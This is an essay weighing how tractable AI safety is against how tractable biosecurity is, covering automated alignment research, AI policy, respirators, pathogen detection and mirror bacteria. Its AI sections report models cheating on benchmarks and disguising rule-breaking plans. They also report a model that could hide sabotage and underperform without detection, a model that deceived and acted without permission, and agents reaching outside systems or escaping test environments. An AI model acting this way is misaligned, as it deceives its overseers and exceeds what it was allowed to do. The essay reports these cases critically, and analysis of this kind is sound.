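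### Research on measurable failures

One reason for optimism is that researchers can reproduce misbehavior in today's AI models. A model may agree with a user's false belief, lie under pressure, or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Public benchmarks (standard sets of tests) measure how often this happens, so researchers can change how a model is trained and rerun the tests to see whether the change helped. They can also deliberately build a flaw into a model to test whether a method detects it.

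AI systems can now do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced failures such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. Five months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported tests of a similar approach on ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

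For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each copy read a shared literature review, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The copies could see one another's results and build on them. They were not allowed to train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another AI system checked their code for both.

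The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

Share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. They also disqualified any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

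The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) reports that their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, they improved behavior in Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations.

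Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

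The comparison favored the agents, as the paper acknowledges. They could test a method, learn from the score and try again, whereas the human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so part of their lead was luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the score without harming the model's other abilities. The researchers might have fixed that problem if they could have seen it.

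The agents' low cost is more impressive than their victory. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human participants received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working the full eight hours. Neither figure includes the chips or the salaries of the people who built the system. If the result holds up, a dollar buys much more of this kind of research than it did a few years ago. But the low cost also gives donors less reason to fund this research, because any large AI company can afford $960 to fix a known flaw in its own product. Donors could probably do more by funding the tests, which people still had to choose and validate.

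The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts, usually because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods reported in the paper came from the 39 flagged attempts, but the monitor was itself an AI system and could have missed subtler cheating.

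Success on small models may not carry over to the models people use. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, nine copies of an earlier Claude model worked on how a weak model can train a stronger one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the copies recovered 97% of the stronger model's potential advantage over the weak one, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But when Anthropic applied the best method to one of its commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

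Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that later agents can do better. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 to train, one that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the agent closed 65% of the gap as measured by an audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is striking because Sonnet 5 was slightly less capable than the model it was training. However, the agent was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit, so the version it trained may differ more from the released one in situations the audit does not cover.

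The study's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, does not. The narrower claim is better supported. The limit also matters for tractability, because closing half of a benchmark gap does not remove half of the risk of an AI takeover. If failures of this kind cause a fifth of that risk, and fixing half of them removes half of that fifth, the work would remove 10% of the total risk, equal to Kwa's baseline for a doubling of resources. If they cause only a fiftieth, the same success would remove 1%.

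### Research that is hard to check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sees no promising approach to the core problem, which is how to get a system much more capable than people to pursue the goals they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that methods which work on weak systems may fail on dangerous ones, and that people would not survive the first serious failure and so could not learn from it. On this view, the experiments with small models prove little, because those models could not take over even if they wanted to. MIRI has since shifted most of its effort to persuading governments and the public to halt the development of more powerful AI. It therefore regards research as close to intractable, but still sees some hope in policy.

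In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) make a more limited argument about plans to have each generation of AI systems do the research that makes the next one safe. Such a plan has to end in an estimate of how likely the new system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers cannot safely test this by giving a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster, so they must infer it from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and examinations of the model's internal workings.

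Evidence from different safety tests is hard to combine. Suppose that ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be close to one in ten if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. In that case, more research of the same kind would make people more confident without making the system much safer.

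Bowkis and colleagues think that using AI systems to do safety research could make mistakes in that research harder to catch, even if the systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those people are least likely to notice. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. In most sciences, later experiments expose bad ideas, as when physicists gave up the aether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. But people might discover a mistake about the safety of a powerful AI system only after they had started using the system.

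Some errors of this sort are already visible. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, according to developer figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. These errors were easy to catch because the tasks had a known answer, but a misleading conclusion about how a future model will behave can't be checked against one.

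One reply is that automated researchers could also improve the methods for checking AI systems. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that they could do a huge amount of experimental work on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, how training carries over to new situations, and how to detect scheming. Another reply is that safety need not depend on alignment alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, combines alignment with isolated test environments, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. More people could improve each of these through ordinary engineering, though MIRI would expect a sufficiently capable system to get around them all.

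The evidence for progress is therefore strongest where researchers have good tests. It has little bearing on MIRI's core problem, but MIRI's failure to find an approach is only weak evidence that none exists, since few people had worked on the problem until recently. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from systems only somewhat more capable than today's should rate the research as more tractable than someone who worries mainly about far more capable systems.

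### Signs that safety has lagged

OpenAI's recent models show that safety can improve in one respect and get worse in another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, stayed within its authorized tasks better than the previous model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior.

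But Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. Modern AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read these steps, usually with another AI system's help, to catch a model planning something it should not do. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as describing a "substantial decrease" and its chief scientist as saying the trend left him "deeply worried".

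These tests measured what the model could do when instructed, and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding coded messages in ordinary text. But the decline weakens one of the main tools for checking whether other safety methods have worked, because a lower rate of misbehavior is less reassuring if the model has also become better at concealing it.

Part of the concern is that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning before it produces any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer follow the resulting models' reasoning at all.

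OpenAI then shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose what it had done. It was also better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to give up early, but the model was now more likely to carry on without permission and to use outside tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train a model to push through obstacles while respecting limits.

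OpenAI's reported decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra can be read as good or bad news about tractability. Tests found a problem before the public got the model, and OpenAI acted on the results at some commercial cost. But its developers had not been able to prevent the problem, even with the resources of one of the world's richest AI companies. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes OpenAI as writing that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

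In 2026, AI agents from several developers also gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems, mostly during training or testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents with its own models to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in reports on earlier models, but measuring them had not been enough to fix them.

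None of this proves that extra safety work is ineffective. The problem can get worse even while safety work helps, if systems become more capable faster than researchers learn to control them. Tractability depends on how much the risk would change if effort were halved or doubled. The large increase in donations in 2026 also came too late to have much effect on the models released that year.

### Laws and voluntary steps

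Policy could reduce the risk even if research goes slowly, by making developers test their systems more carefully or stop when the tests go badly. The European Union has the strongest powers to do this so far. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and can restrict a model's availability. The EU has postponed other parts of the law that cover uses such as hiring and credit, but these have little to do with catastrophe.

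New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are tiny sums for a company as large as Anthropic. Illinois also has a law that provides for audits of AI developers.

These laws mainly require companies to look for dangers and disclose them, so their value depends on how good the tests are. An auditor cannot report a flaw that no available method can find, and a company cannot report an incident that its monitoring missed. Better research would therefore make the laws more effective. The laws also make research more useful, because a company that must pass an audit has more reason to use what researchers discover.

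Companies have taken larger steps voluntarily. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI paused again in September after a security failure and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have its own agents try to break out of their test environments, then repaired the previously unknown weaknesses they found.

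An eleven-day pause is long enough to close security holes but hardly long enough to solve an alignment problem, and the company decided for itself when to resume. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, goes further in principle, arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run of this kind continues. Ideally this documentation would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used for aircraft and nuclear power plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and grants that AI developers cannot yet match the rigor of those industries.

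On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit noted that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, along with a dialogue on what it calls superintelligence. The channel could keep an accident from becoming an international crisis. The dialogue could lead to limits on development later, but the two countries have not agreed to any.

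Voluntary commitments are also easy to withdraw. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A later revision of the same policy narrowed the definition of a dangerous biological capability from one that would significantly help an attacker to one that could replace scarce, world-class expertise. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, considers this a further weakening, because attackers face many obstacles besides a lack of expertise, and a model might help overcome them.

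Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge shows how competition limits what a company will do alone. A company that pauses bears the whole loss of customers and staff but shares the benefit with everyone else. Customers will pay for some kinds of safety, such as an assistant that does not delete their files, but they have little reason to pay for protecting strangers from an AI takeover. The pressure is probably greatest when several companies are closely matched, because one of them could then lose its lead after even a short delay.

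A rule that covers every competitor removes much of this penalty. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. His reason was that other companies might go further even if OpenAI held back. A standard would still not cover companies that refused to join, and a national law does not cover foreign developers. Policy work is probably most useful where it turns something companies already say they want into a requirement for all of them. Mandatory safety documentation, which OpenAI has called for, is an obvious candidate.

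### How much extra effort caused

These steps are evidence of tractability only if extra research or advocacy helped cause them. The link is weak for OpenAI's pauses, which followed security failures and the company's own test results. OpenAI would have had to repair its systems whether or not a nonprofit had asked it to. The White House accord also came after months of incidents and public warnings from the heads of AI companies, so the effect of advocates is hard to isolate.

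Advocates can more plausibly take credit for the RAISE Act. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, before the incidents of 2026. AI safety groups supported the bill, and much of the industry opposed it. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to a California law. Advocacy may have helped create the law, and opponents' lobbying may have weakened it. But legislators might have passed something similar without the safety groups, since many voters were already worried about AI.

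Security research provides the clearest recent example of what nonprofits can add. In a pilot review in 2026, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI might have found the same weaknesses later, and its own agents did find others. Still, outsiders identified these, and donors had paid for much of Redwood's capacity to do such work.

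A fair estimate would credit a project only with what it changed. If a campaign brings a law forward by six months, it should get credit for six months of the law's benefits, minus the value of any provisions its supporters had to give up. If the law would never have passed otherwise, the campaign deserves credit for many years of benefits. To estimate the difference a campaign made, evaluators could interview legislators, compare successive drafts, or look at similar states where advocates had less money. But they would learn only how effective past campaigns were on average. The next one might be less effective, because it would have to find new arguments or approach officials who had already heard the old ones.

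Some research would also happen without outside funding. Chen and colleagues showed that improving scores on ten failures costs very little, but Anthropic would probably have pursued the idea anyway. An extra dollar matters more for work that companies neglect, such as independent tests, methods that competitors can share, and research that might give a company reason to stop.

### Whether more effort could do harm

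The formula assumes that doubling the work on a problem solves some of it. For AI, extra work might increase the risk. In the discussion of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, one reader reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who has led grantmaking on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, had said almost all the AI governance projects he looked into were as likely to do harm as good. If the possible harms and benefits are equally large, the average project of this kind has an expected value of zero, however neglected the field is.

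Safety research can make AI more useful and so speed up its development. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Concern about safety also contributed to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, now two of the leading AI companies. In 2017 Coefficient Giving granted OpenAI $30 million, hoping to influence its approach to safety. It is still hard to say whether the grant made the world safer.

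Automated research raises the same concern, because a tool built for safety research could do more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Bowkis and colleagues point out that it is usually easier to measure whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safer. Agents that learn by trying many ideas and keeping those that score well should therefore be better at improving capabilities than safety. Chen and colleagues share this worry, since the failures that matter most may appear only in tasks lasting several days, which are slow and expensive to test.

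Policy work can provoke a backlash. In 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Advocates may not have caused either, since the industry had its own reasons to resist regulation. But a campaign that wins a weak state law and provokes a federal ban on stronger ones would make things worse.

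The best reply to Muehlhauser's remark is that funders do not have to choose projects at random. Suppose that half of all projects help and half do equal harm, and that a funder can tell which are which 80% of the time. Of the projects it supports, 80% will help and 20% will do harm, so the average grant does 60% as much good as one that is certain to help. That figure falls to 20% if the funder is right 60% of the time, and to zero if it is right half the time. Cutting tractability to 20% of its original value would be enough to reverse Ord's ranking of AI above engineered pathogens, if the two fields were otherwise equal and there were no similar doubt about whether work on pathogens helps. The value of AI policy grants therefore depends heavily on the funder's judgment, more so than in a field where most projects at least do no harm.

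There is also a limit to how much safety research can speed up AI. Safety receives at most one dollar for every $280 or so that four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. If a dollar of safety research sped up AI as much as a dollar of their investment, doubling the safety field would speed up AI by less than 0.4%. Even if safety research were ten times as potent, the effect would be under 4%, or about two months over five years. These averages could mislead, because one influential idea can have an effect far out of proportion to its cost. One possible example is learning from human feedback, but Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, has argued that companies had other ways to make language models useful, and that avoiding the method might have slowed progress at first but led to a more sudden jump later.

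The possibility of backlash is a stronger reason to choose policy projects carefully than to avoid them. If safety groups stopped their work, companies would still lobby against regulation, and legislators would hear less from people outside the industry. A major accident could lead to hurried laws, which would probably be better if experts had already drafted and debated some options. Proposals that companies have publicly endorsed, such as outside audits, are less likely to provoke backlash than a proposal to shut down the industry, but they would also do less good if MIRI is right about the danger.

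Funders can reduce the other risks by favoring work that does little to make AI more capable, such as better security, independent audits and tests for deception. A general system for automated research could make AI more capable, because a developer could replace its safety benchmarks with coding problems and leave the rest unchanged. Chen and colleagues have published the code for such a system. The largest AI companies probably had similar tools already, so the release may have done little to speed them up, while giving researchers outside those companies a cheap way to work on safety.

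## Whether more effort would reduce biological risk

Work on biological defenses is less likely than AI policy to do harm by accident, since a stockpile of masks, for example, is of little use to an attacker. It also produces things people can test today, such as filters and lamps. Some people who consider AI the larger danger recommend working on biology for these reasons. But it is unclear who will pay for the defenses before a disaster, and some critics doubt that biological risks threaten humanity's existence.

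### The case for moving from AI to biology

In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Coefficient Giving, recommended biosecurity work to generalists in AI safety and policy, such as people who are good at operations, writing or conceptual research. She did so despite putting existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and only 1–3% from biology. She thought biosecurity was much more neglected and offered generalists straightforward work that could remove a large part of the problem. She thought such work was much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research.

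She thought the switch would suit people who could not tell whether their AI work was doing any good, and people trained in engineering or the physical sciences. She thought it would also suit people who would rather work on technical problems with quick feedback than on communications and politics, but who are not a good fit for machine-learning research. She suggested working on pathogen detection, stockpiles of protective equipment, and sterilization.

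Cotra also wrote that biology was "definitely not my lane". Her view of the size of the risk came largely from her colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme. Julian Hazell, in *JulianHazell's Quick takes*, endorsed her advice but said he had not thought about it much either. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on one specialist, who was recruiting for the work at the time.

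The forecaster Eli Lifland asked Cotra what the 1–3% covered. She guessed that it included people using AI to design a weapon but not an AI using one to take over. Lifland also objected that comparing chances of catastrophe leaves out the value of making a future with AI go better. Cotra agreed that this could be a strong reason to stay in AI, but said that most generalists in the field were working on takeover or misuse.

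Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people work full-time on strategies for the worst biological cases. The September 2025 count found 1,100 people in AI safety, so on these numbers biological risk is at least 11 times as neglected as AI risk. At the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, AI risk is 12.5 times as important as biological risk. These two factors nearly cancel, so even a small advantage in tractability would favor work on biology. But the figure of 100 excludes thousands of government staff, and some of their work would help in the worst cases. The AI count also includes people whose work has little to do with a takeover.

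### Masks and clean air

Snyder-Beattie's plan, *The Four Pillars*, starts from the fact that a pathogen has to enter a body to harm it. Preparing a drug for every known threat would fail against a determined attacker, who could choose or create a different pathogen. He proposes masks, protected buildings and early detection to keep essential services running while scientists develop a vaccine or treatment. He thinks the masks, buildings and detection could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

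He prefers elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubbery masks with filters that last about six months. The table gives his estimates. A protection factor of 100 means one particle in 100 gets through.

| Mask | Daily cost over six months | Price | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 5–10 cents | 5–10 cents | Under 10 |
| N95 (disposable) | 25–50 cents | 50 cents to $1 | 10 to 100 |
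| Elastomeric respirator | 10–50 cents | $20–80 | 100 to 1,000 or more |
| Powered respirator | $5–15 | $600–2,500 | About 10,000 |

If a mask cuts particles by a factor of 100 in both the air the wearer breathes in and the air they breathe out, two people wearing one reduce the particles passing between them by a factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. Snyder-Beattie believes that would stop even measles.

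He estimates that respirators for 30 million critical workers in the United States would cost less than $500 million, or under $17 each. That is below the prices in the table, although some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5. At $50 each, the 30 million respirators would cost $1.5 billion. Protecting the same share of the world's population would take about 720 million respirators, which at $17 each would cost $12 billion, far more than the budget of less than $1 billion. But respirators keep for 10 to 20 years, so a $500 million stockpile would cost $25–50 million for each year of protection.

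Predicting whether people will wear a mask is harder than measuring how well it filters air. In a trial in Bangladeshi villages during the Covid-19 pandemic, Jason Abaluck of Yale and his colleagues raised mask wearing from 13% to 42% by giving out masks and promoting them. Symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Snyder-Beattie expects far more people to wear masks if infection means almost certain death, which is plausible, but no trial can test it. The masks must also reach people in time, and in 2020 the US national stockpile did not have enough N95s for essential workers.

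People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they also need clean indoor air. Far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, damages microbes in the air, but the outer layers of the skin and eyes absorb most of it before it can do much harm. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, far-UVC lamps removed more than 90% of airborne bacteria. Results from occupied buildings are less impressive. A trial of ultraviolet air-disinfection units in South Australian care homes found about 9% fewer respiratory infections on its main measure, a difference that could have been due to chance. Residents also caught infections in places without the units, so installing them throughout the homes might work better. Far-UVC lamps produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, and they are still expensive for ordinary homes.

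In an emergency, people could instead filter the air or fill it with a vapor that kills microbes. One candidate is triethylene glycol, which the natural gas industry uses. The United States makes enough each year to continuously treat all of the country's industrial floor space and some homes. The vapor seems safe to breathe, but Snyder-Beattie wants more studies of its safety and effectiveness.

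He also proposes spending $5–10 million a year to develop a guide that ordinary people could follow to protect a building within two weeks, using materials already available or stockpiled. The goal is to cut pathogens from outside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Nobody has shown that untrained people can do this. Hospital cleanrooms achieve comparable protection, and bomb shelters in Finland and Switzerland can keep out biological weapons, but those two countries have only about 0.2% of the world's people.

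### Detection, vaccines and DNA orders

A disease that spreads for months before it causes symptoms could infect most people before anyone put on a mask. HIV circulated for decades before doctors noticed it in the 1980s. Metagenomic sequencing could give an earlier warning, because it reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, instead of looking for particular diseases. Snyder-Beattie wants a system that detects any new pathogen by the time about 0.1% of people have caught it. If infections then doubled every three days, they would reach half the population after nine doublings, or 27 days. He thinks initial programmes could do this for less than $100 million a year. Pilot projects have begun, but none has yet had to detect a stealthy engineered pathogen.

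The US government's experience with air monitoring is discouraging. BioWatch, a network of air samplers set up after the 2001 anthrax attacks, checks for a fixed list of pathogens and can take 36 hours to produce a result. In more than seven million tests, it detected natural microbes 149 times and never detected an attack. There may have been no attack to detect, so this record is weak evidence of whether BioWatch would catch one.

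Early detection also helps only if people report what they find and act on it. A strain of bird flu spread among American dairy cattle for about four months, reaching 26 dairy sites in eight states, before tests confirmed it in March 2024. Some farmers then avoided testing because a positive result could hurt their business. The agriculture department took an average of 24 days to share genetic data from its samples, compared with 8 days at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In Snyder-Beattie's example, a 24-day delay would use up almost all of the warning time.

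Regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was a record. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to cut that time to 100 days.

Treating or vaccinating against one pathogen at a time also favors the attacker. After 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. A researcher later recreated horsepox, a related virus, for about $100,000. Snyder-Beattie infers that defense can cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as attack, even if evading controls made a real weapon ten times as expensive. A respirator avoids this problem because it works against whatever pathogen the attacker chooses.

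Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent an attack by checking each order and who placed it. The main costs are software and staff to review suspicious orders. In *The Precipice*, Ord reported that companies screened about 80% of orders. But screening is weakest against dangers nobody has seen before, and it cannot stop someone who gets DNA without using a careful supplier. Developers are working on both problems, but their solutions need nearly all suppliers to take part.

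Most screening of synthetic DNA orders is voluntary, though the largest companies do it. A 2024 US policy would have required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. A bill to close the gap was before the Senate in February 2026.

It is hard to know how many attacks screening has prevented, if any. Controls on ingredients have worked elsewhere. After a 2005 law restricted sales of a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine, the number of illegal laboratories police found fell by over 65% within two years. Restrictions on DNA would be harder to design because so many legitimate researchers need it.

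### Why the work looks tractable

In a later post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, Snyder-Beattie attributes more than 95% of existential biological risk to attacks on human bodies, less than 5% to attacks on agriculture, and less than 1% to attacks on the planet's habitability. Most of the risk to people comes through the air, since food, water and skin are easier to protect. If he is right, a few physical products could address most of the risk, including the risk from weapons that nobody has thought of yet.

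In 2020, Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, described a similar way to end the danger, using barriers, sterilization and sequencing that work against any pathogen. Snyder-Beattie used to think humanity could not afford such defenses until advanced AI had made it much richer. After more calculations, he now thinks existing respirators and air filters would protect a household even in a very bad case. Philanthropists might be able to protect tens of millions of people with their current budgets.

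Feedback is also quicker than in much of AI safety. An engineer can release harmless particles into a room, count how many get through a filter, and try a better filter the same afternoon. No test this direct can show whether a very capable AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. The defenses would also be useful in ordinary pandemics. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate of about a 50% chance of one at least as bad as Covid-19 within 25 years.

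In an 80,000 Hours interview with Snyder-Beattie, the host said his team thought the plan could reduce the worst biological risks by at least half. Halving a risk of 1–3% removes 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. If that cost $1 billion, the same sum would have to remove about 2–8% of Cotra's AI risk to do as much good. At Kwa's baseline of 10% per doubling, adding $1 billion to the 2026 total for AI safety would remove about 5–7% of the AI risk, so the money would do roughly as much good in either field. But the $1 billion figure is probably too low for global protection, and the team has an interest in thinking its plan will work.

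### Buyers, recruits and treaties

Demand for most of these products rises in a pandemic and then collapses. A company that makes respirators cannot keep a factory idle for ten years in case someone needs it. Governments are the natural customers, but their budgets change with each administration, and after a disaster governments tend to buy protection against the same kind of disaster. Philanthropists could pay for a first stockpile and show that it works, but governments would probably have to pay for most of the rest.

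The work also needs people who can build organizations. Snyder-Beattie says that his team makes few grants by waiting for applications and usually has to find someone to run a project. In 2025 he was looking for someone to lead a nonprofit that would manage the manufacture and distribution of respirators. Money alone would not fill that job, so this supports Cotra's advice about careers more than it supports moving donations. Recruitment is slow partly because specialists avoid discussing how an attack might work, for fear of giving someone ideas.

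Treaties do little to make up for the lack of buyers or recruits. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Countries spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Soviet Union broke the convention in the 1970s and 1980s with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and the State Department says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes today.

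The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its most disputed part for later negotiations. That part was an annex on how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and how much of the resulting vaccine supply they would get in return. The agreement could not open for signature without the annex, and 60 countries must ratify it before it takes effect. Faster sharing of samples would help countries detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. However, the agreement is mostly about ordinary pandemics, and the United States has left the WHO.

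### Thorstad's objection

This work would do little to reduce existential risk if biology poses hardly any. Replying to Cotra, the philosopher David Thorstad wrote that there was not much evidence of existential risk from biology. He had found it hard to get people to tell him what worried them, and when they did, he did not find it plausible.

*Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad 2023) reviews Ord's arguments for a 1-in-30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics. Past plagues killed 25–50% of the people in some regions without ending civilization there. Disease is the confirmed cause of only one known mammal extinction, that of a rat on Christmas Island. In a thousand-page study for the US government on the risks of making viruses more dangerous in laboratories, the highest modeled death toll was 80 million. According to a weapons expert quoted by Thorstad, even the Soviet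 bioweapons programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

Ord also asked what would happen once a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, could create a pandemic. Thorstad answers that a question is not an argument, and he disputes that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. He thinks a claim as extreme as Ord's needs much stronger evidence.

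Other evidence supports the sceptics. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related subjects every year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters are still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, biologists rated extinction from engineered pathogens a hundred times as likely as superforecasters did. But Williams reports that the biologists expected fewer attacks with at least 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did. It is odd, though not contradictory, to expect fewer large attacks but think extinction so much more likely.

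Some of Thorstad's arguments are weaker. He observes that Covid-19 would not have threatened civilization even if it had happened 10,000 times with different luck. Steven Byrnes replied that the relevant comparison is 10,000 different pandemics, some of which could be far deadlier. Another reader questioned Thorstad's claim that most experts disagree with Ord, because Thorstad had cited only a few groups of researchers. History is also a limited guide to new technologies.

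Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle. Snyder-Beattie says he knows of many relevant examples that he won't describe in public. That may be responsible, but it means outsiders can't check his evidence. The difference matters a lot to donors. If the true risk is the superforecasters' 0.01%, Cotra's 1–3% is 100 to 300 times too high, and the existential case for biology over AI fails, though the case for preventing ordinary pandemics would remain.

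### Mirror life

Snyder-Beattie answered Thorstad with the example of mirror bacteria, which specialists discuss openly. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things use mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. No such organism exists. If someone made one, the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize it, and it could feed on the few nutrients in blood that have no left or right form. It might also persist in soil and dust, and avoiding sick people would not protect against exposure from those sources.

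Snyder-Beattie estimates that the entire US production of antibiotics, including those for livestock, would cover about 10% of the population. He thinks a mirror bacterium released tomorrow would have between a 10% and an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, is less worried. He told Scientific American, in *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would be at a severe competitive disadvantage and would not survive well.

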